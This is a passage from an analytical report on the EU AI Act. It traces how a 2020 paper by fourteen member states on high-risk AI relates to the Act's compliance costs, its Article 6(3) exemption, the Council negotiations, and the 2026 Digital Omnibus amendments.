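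The European Commission started from an upper estimate of €65 billion for AI investment across the EU in 2025. Applying the requirements to every system would cost about €3 billion, and applying them only to high-risk systems would cost €100 million to €500 million. At Voss's 35%, the cost would be about €1 billion. These differences support the fourteen governments' view that the size of the high-risk class matters greatly, and they count against binding requirements for every system. They are less relevant to EDRi and Access Now's proposal, since an impact assessment is only part of what high-risk systems would need.

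Certification could cost a company more than meeting the requirements. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside examination would cost €16,800 to €23,000 per AI system. A company without a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep its products up to standard, would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Commission expected most high-risk AI systems to need only internal checks, and most companies that needed an outside assessor to have a quality management system already. The cost could be prohibitive for a newcomer without one. By the Commission's figures, the average small or medium-sized company adds €174,000 of value a year, which is less than the lowest estimate of the set-up cost.

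Voss thought the official estimates were too low. He criticised them for assuming an hourly wage of €32, when AI developers and compliance specialists earn far more, and for leaving out legal advice, an omission Renda and colleagues acknowledge. His own figure of "at least" €400,000 for a quality management system is closer to a maximum, since it matches the study's highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. Against Voss's view, the Commission pointed out that the cost model assumes companies start from nothing on every requirement, which few do.

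The benefits are even less certain. The Commission cited an analysis in which a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. It compared a common framework with separate national ones, so it supports the case for the single market that both Germany and the fourteen governments wanted. It does not show whether strict common rules would create more trust than lenient ones.

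### What companies said in 2025

Hacker and colleagues interviewed 15 people from companies and civil-society organisations in September and October 2025, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people to get a range of views, so the results cannot show how common any problem is. Their white paper was also commissioned. The main requirements for high-risk AI did not yet apply, so the companies were partly describing what they expected.

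Some companies said they limited or avoided high-risk AI, even when this lost them business. Others reported slower development, reluctant clients and hesitant investors. The fourteen governments had warned of this harm to innovation. Small companies felt it more because they had fewer lawyers and less money.

But companies had more trouble with the AI Act's overlap with laws on medical devices, machinery and finance than with the Act itself. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment repeated what German banking rules already required. In 2020 the fourteen governments had asked the EU to avoid such overlaps, and this part of their case has held up well. It is an argument for better coordination, however, and would apply equally to a strict or a lenient law.

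Many interviewees welcomed the Act as a common standard that could strengthen public trust, which fits Germany's view. But one of them, Maria Zerhusen of the company Empion, said companies that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage because they paid for compliance while others ignored the rules, which no authority yet enforced. The interviewees described customers turning to large providers, whose products they assumed to be compliant, whereas the fourteen governments had expected customers to reward the more careful companies.

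## What the AI Act took from the paper, and whether the paper caused it

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the fourteen governments could recognise much of their paper in it. In its impact assessment, the Commission had compared five options:

- a voluntary European label
- separate rules for individual sectors
- binding rules for high-risk AI only
- binding rules for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest
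- binding rules for all AI

The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for the rest, the option closest to the paper. A voluntary label alone would have bound only the companies that applied for it, and careless companies are the least likely to apply.

The table follows the fourteen governments' main requests through the AI Act. The general approach is the position that the member states agreed on in the Council before negotiating with the Parliament. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision.

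| Request in 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 | General approach, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear definition of AI (Denmark wanted a narrow one) | Software built with listed techniques, including statistical ones | Machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based systems with some autonomy | Systems with some autonomy that infer from their input how to produce an output |
| Few high-risk systems, identified by impact and probability | Every use on a list, plus some products | The same, except listed systems whose output is "purely accessory" | The same, except listed systems that pose no significant risk |
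| Self-regulation for other AI | Voluntary codes | Voluntary codes | Voluntary codes |
| A voluntary European label | No | No | No |
| Experiments and pilot projects | Optional sandboxes | Optional sandboxes and tests in real conditions | At least one sandbox per member state |

### A narrower definition of AI

Under the 2021 proposal, the bank's simple formula for scoring loan applicants would have counted as AI, because the list of techniques included statistical methods. Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council narrowed the definition to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The final Act has no list of techniques, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

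The bank still can't be sure that it is outside the law. A computer fitted its formula to past loans, and lawyers can argue about whether that makes the formula AI. This matters a lot to the bank because scoring people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list. Denmark got a narrower definition than the Commission had proposed, but it is still unclear whether that definition covers companies' simple statistical tools.

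### Article 6(3) and the CV-ranking tool

The Commission's proposal automatically classed any system with a use on the list as high-risk. The Czech Republic, one of the fourteen signatories, chaired the Council in the second half of 2022 and added the condition that a listed system would be high-risk only if it had a real influence on a decision and was not "purely accessory", according to a Euractiv report quoted in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) describes the Council's text as a whole as more business-friendly than the Commission's.

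This condition became Article 6(3) of the final Act. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for a later assessment. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, for example to predict how well they will do a job. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before selling it.

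The supermarket chain's CV-ranking tool is on the list because the list includes recruitment. Its supplier cannot get the exemption by arguing that the tool only prepares a recruiter's decision, because ranking applicants by suitability is profiling. The supplier would have had a better chance under the Council's 2022 text, which had no profiling rule. A program that only removes duplicate applications or puts CVs into a common format could still qualify for the exemption.

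The tool is high-risk under the Act, as it was in the invented scoring example, though nobody has to calculate a score. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as the fourteen governments had wanted. However, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators made most of that assessment in the abstract when they wrote the list, and that companies must make part of the concrete assessment themselves. This falls short of the objective method the governments had asked for, because a company is hardly objective about its own product.

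The October paper left open whether impact and probability should narrow the list of risky uses or replace it. Article 6(3) of the AI Act uses them to narrow the list, through an exemption that can remove a harmless system from the high-risk class but can't add a dangerous one that legislators overlooked.

### Codes without a label, and duties nobody had requested

For AI that is neither high-risk nor subject to another specific duty, Article 95 only requires authorities to encourage codes of conduct, under which companies may, for example, choose to follow some of the high-risk requirements. This is the self-regulation that the fourteen governments wanted, but without the European label that was supposed to make it profitable. A buyer will rarely know which code a supplier follows. The CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, doesn't help a careful company stand out because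 it is compulsory for high-risk AI.

Other parts of the Act go against the paper's approach. Legislators banned some uses of AI. They also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which Germany had wanted and Denmark had doubted. Some users of high-risk AI, mainly public bodies, must assess its effects on fundamental rights. This is a limited version of the assessment that EDRi and Access Now had demanded for every system.

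The Act departs most from the paper in its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of these models have binding duties whatever the models are used for, such as documenting them and summarising the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes these rules as a parallel track to the usual classification by risk. The fourteen governments had wanted to regulate AI according to the risk of each use, but they wrote two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the paper shows little about what they would have thought of these duties in 2020.

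### Did the paper cause the resemblance?

The law's main structure comes from the White Paper, which predates the October paper, and much of the draft's wording comes from a 2008 EU decision on product safety, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

On 1–2 October 2020, about a week before the paper became public, the leaders of all 27 member states also asked the Commission for a "clear, objective definition" of high-risk AI. Some of the fourteen governments may have pushed for that request, but the Commission would have received it without their paper.

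The later negotiations in the Council provide better evidence of influence. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of 3 November, contains Denmark's comments on the proposal. Denmark again wrote that innovation and trustworthiness should be "two sides of the same coin". It asked for a narrower definition of AI that mentioned autonomy, and for a clause excluding systems that only follow fixed rules. It also thought a listed system should count as high-risk only if a risk assessment confirmed it. The final Act contains all of these changes in some form.

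Denmark was still using the paper's language a year later, and it got much of what it wanted. But Denmark pointed out that autonomy was already part of the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and of the one written by the Commission's expert group. The final definition closely follows the OECD's, which explains its similarity to what Denmark wanted at least as well as the paper does.

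The Council of the EU (2021) compiled a second working paper two weeks later. It contains comments from twelve of the fourteen signatories (all but Ireland and Luxembourg) and from five states that had not signed, so the two groups can be compared.

| Position in the 2021 comments | Signatories (12) | Non-signatories (5) |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of AI is, or may be, too broad | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Sweden | Austria, Slovakia |
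| A listed use should not be enough to make a system high-risk | Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Poland | None |

On the definition, this comes to two thirds of the signatories and two fifths of the others. With so few states, the difference means little, because one more non-signatory would almost have closed the gap. The pattern on high-risk systems is more suggestive. But the Council blacked out parts of the table before releasing it, so a state that seems not to have commented may have done so.

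The signatories did not appear to follow a common position. The Czech government wanted to delete the whole part on high-risk AI unless the Commission could prove that existing law had failed to cover a harmful system, while Denmark supported the framework. Portugal wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to the high-risk list, such as digital assistants that offer medical or financial advice. Belgium favoured a broader ban on recognising people by their features in public places.

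The Czech Republic is the most plausible link between the paper and Article 6(3). It signed the paper in 2020, asked in 2021 that listed systems count only where the risk "is really high", and then held the presidency when the exemption entered the text. This is good evidence that the Czech government influenced the law, but weaker evidence that the paper did, because a government so sceptical of the high-risk rules would probably have wanted an exemption anyway.

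The exemption also had supporters outside the group. The industry federation BusinessEurope asked for a more nuanced high-risk classification and welcomed the reference to autonomy in the definition. In 2023 the Parliament also wanted listed systems to count as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk.

Academic accounts of the negotiations have mostly looked for influences other than the paper. Haziyev (2025), in *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, studies how France and Germany influenced the Act and why their positions differed. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* mentions lobbying by the French president for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, and lobbying by large technology companies and LAION, a German non-profit that promotes open-source AI.

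The paper may still have influenced the Act in ways that are hard to document. It showed the Commission early that a group large enough to block the law would object to a broad high-risk class, and it may have helped the governments find allies. But no provision of the Act is hard to explain without the paper.

### France finds new partners

By November 2023, you could not reliably tell a government's position from whether it had signed the 2020 paper. France, a signatory, joined Germany and Italy, which had not signed, in a new paper on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build applications. The three governments wanted developers of these models to follow codes of conduct and publish basic technical information, with no penalties at first.

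This approach applied the 2020 paper's preference for soft law to a new technology, but with different supporters. Germany had argued in 2020 that binding rules create trust, but now preferred codes of conduct for some of the most powerful AI. France and Germany both had young companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

Another signatory, Spain, chaired the Council at the time. Carme Artigas, who had signed the 2020 paper for Spain, led the talks with the Parliament. The provisional deal they reached on 9 December 2023 included binding duties for general-purpose models. Codes remained mainly as a way for developers to show that they meet those duties, and open-source models got some exemptions.

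### Denmark's presidency and the call for a pause

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most requirements for high-risk AI systems were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to comply, which were late.

Denmark held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries asked for input on AI Act's delays, simplification* that in September Denmark asked the other governments how to respond to the delay and which parts of the law to simplify. It also asked whether the delay could justify a "pause", according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. Stieffatre reports in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that the Czech Republic, Finland, Portugal and Lithuania also supported the possibility of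 a pause. All of these except Lithuania had signed the 2020 paper.

Denmark was not solely responsible for the delay that followed. The Commission was already considering a postponement when Denmark sent out its questions. The late standards were also a practical problem, and would have been one regardless of Denmark's views in 2020.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. The Danish presidency told the other governments in a discussion paper that it wanted a deal before the requirements took effect in August 2026 (Council of the EU, 2025).

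### Denmark against a larger carve-out

In early 2026 Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and five other countries asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. The centre-right group in the Parliament wanted to go further and move all industrial sectors to a lighter regime, under which the Act would no longer apply directly to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

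Denmark opposed this. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, its joint paper with Slovenia and Spain, argued that the move would be "deregulation, not simplification". Manufacturers would no longer have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, because the product laws do not contain equivalent ones. The EU would also have to start writing separate standards for each sector, even though late standards had caused the delay.

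The three governments used machinery law as an example. Both it and the AI Act aim at safe products and require some manufacturers to have a quality management system, but under machinery law that system does not have to cover the data used to train an AI. As alternatives, the governments proposed a single application and assessment under both laws, joint guidelines, and standards that show where the AI Act adds something to a product law.

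This fits Denmark's position in 2020, when it wanted the EU to rely on existing law first and add new rules where that law left serious risks uncovered. Denmark now argued that product laws left such risks uncovered. Germany had wanted the stricter law in 2020 but now took the other side. It wanted to move industrial regulation out of the Act's direct reach, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement*.

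### What the EU adopted in 2026

The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council gave its final approval later that month, and the amendment became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most high-risk requirements would have applied.

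Those requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus also met some of the requests from 2020.

| Request in 2020 | Change in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid duplicating existing law | AI in machinery only has to meet machinery safety rules, which must give equivalent protection | For machinery |
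| Keep the high-risk class small | AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure endangers nobody | Partly, for products |
| Reduce the burden on small companies | Simpler documentation, and priority in a new EU-level sandbox | Partly |
| Learn from experiments | The EU-level sandbox and more real-world testing, but member states have until August 2027 to open their own | Partly |
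| Create a European label | None | No |

Under the new rule for products, the high-risk requirements should apply to a lift whose AI controls the brakes, but not to one whose AI only shortens waiting times. This is close to what the fourteen governments meant by looking at the impact of a failure.

Denmark lost the argument on machinery. To avoid overlaps, the amendment moved machinery law to the part of the Act's annex that covers products to which the Act does not apply directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. But the Act still applies directly to AI in many other products, so the carve-out is much smaller than the one Denmark opposed.

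The EU tightened other parts of the law. It banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people, and it gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise AI built on general-purpose models.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mainly gave itself more time. That description fits the supplier of the CV-ranking tool, which gained sixteen months but will then face largely the same requirements. It fits a machinery manufacturer less well, because the manufacturer no longer has to comply with two overlapping laws.
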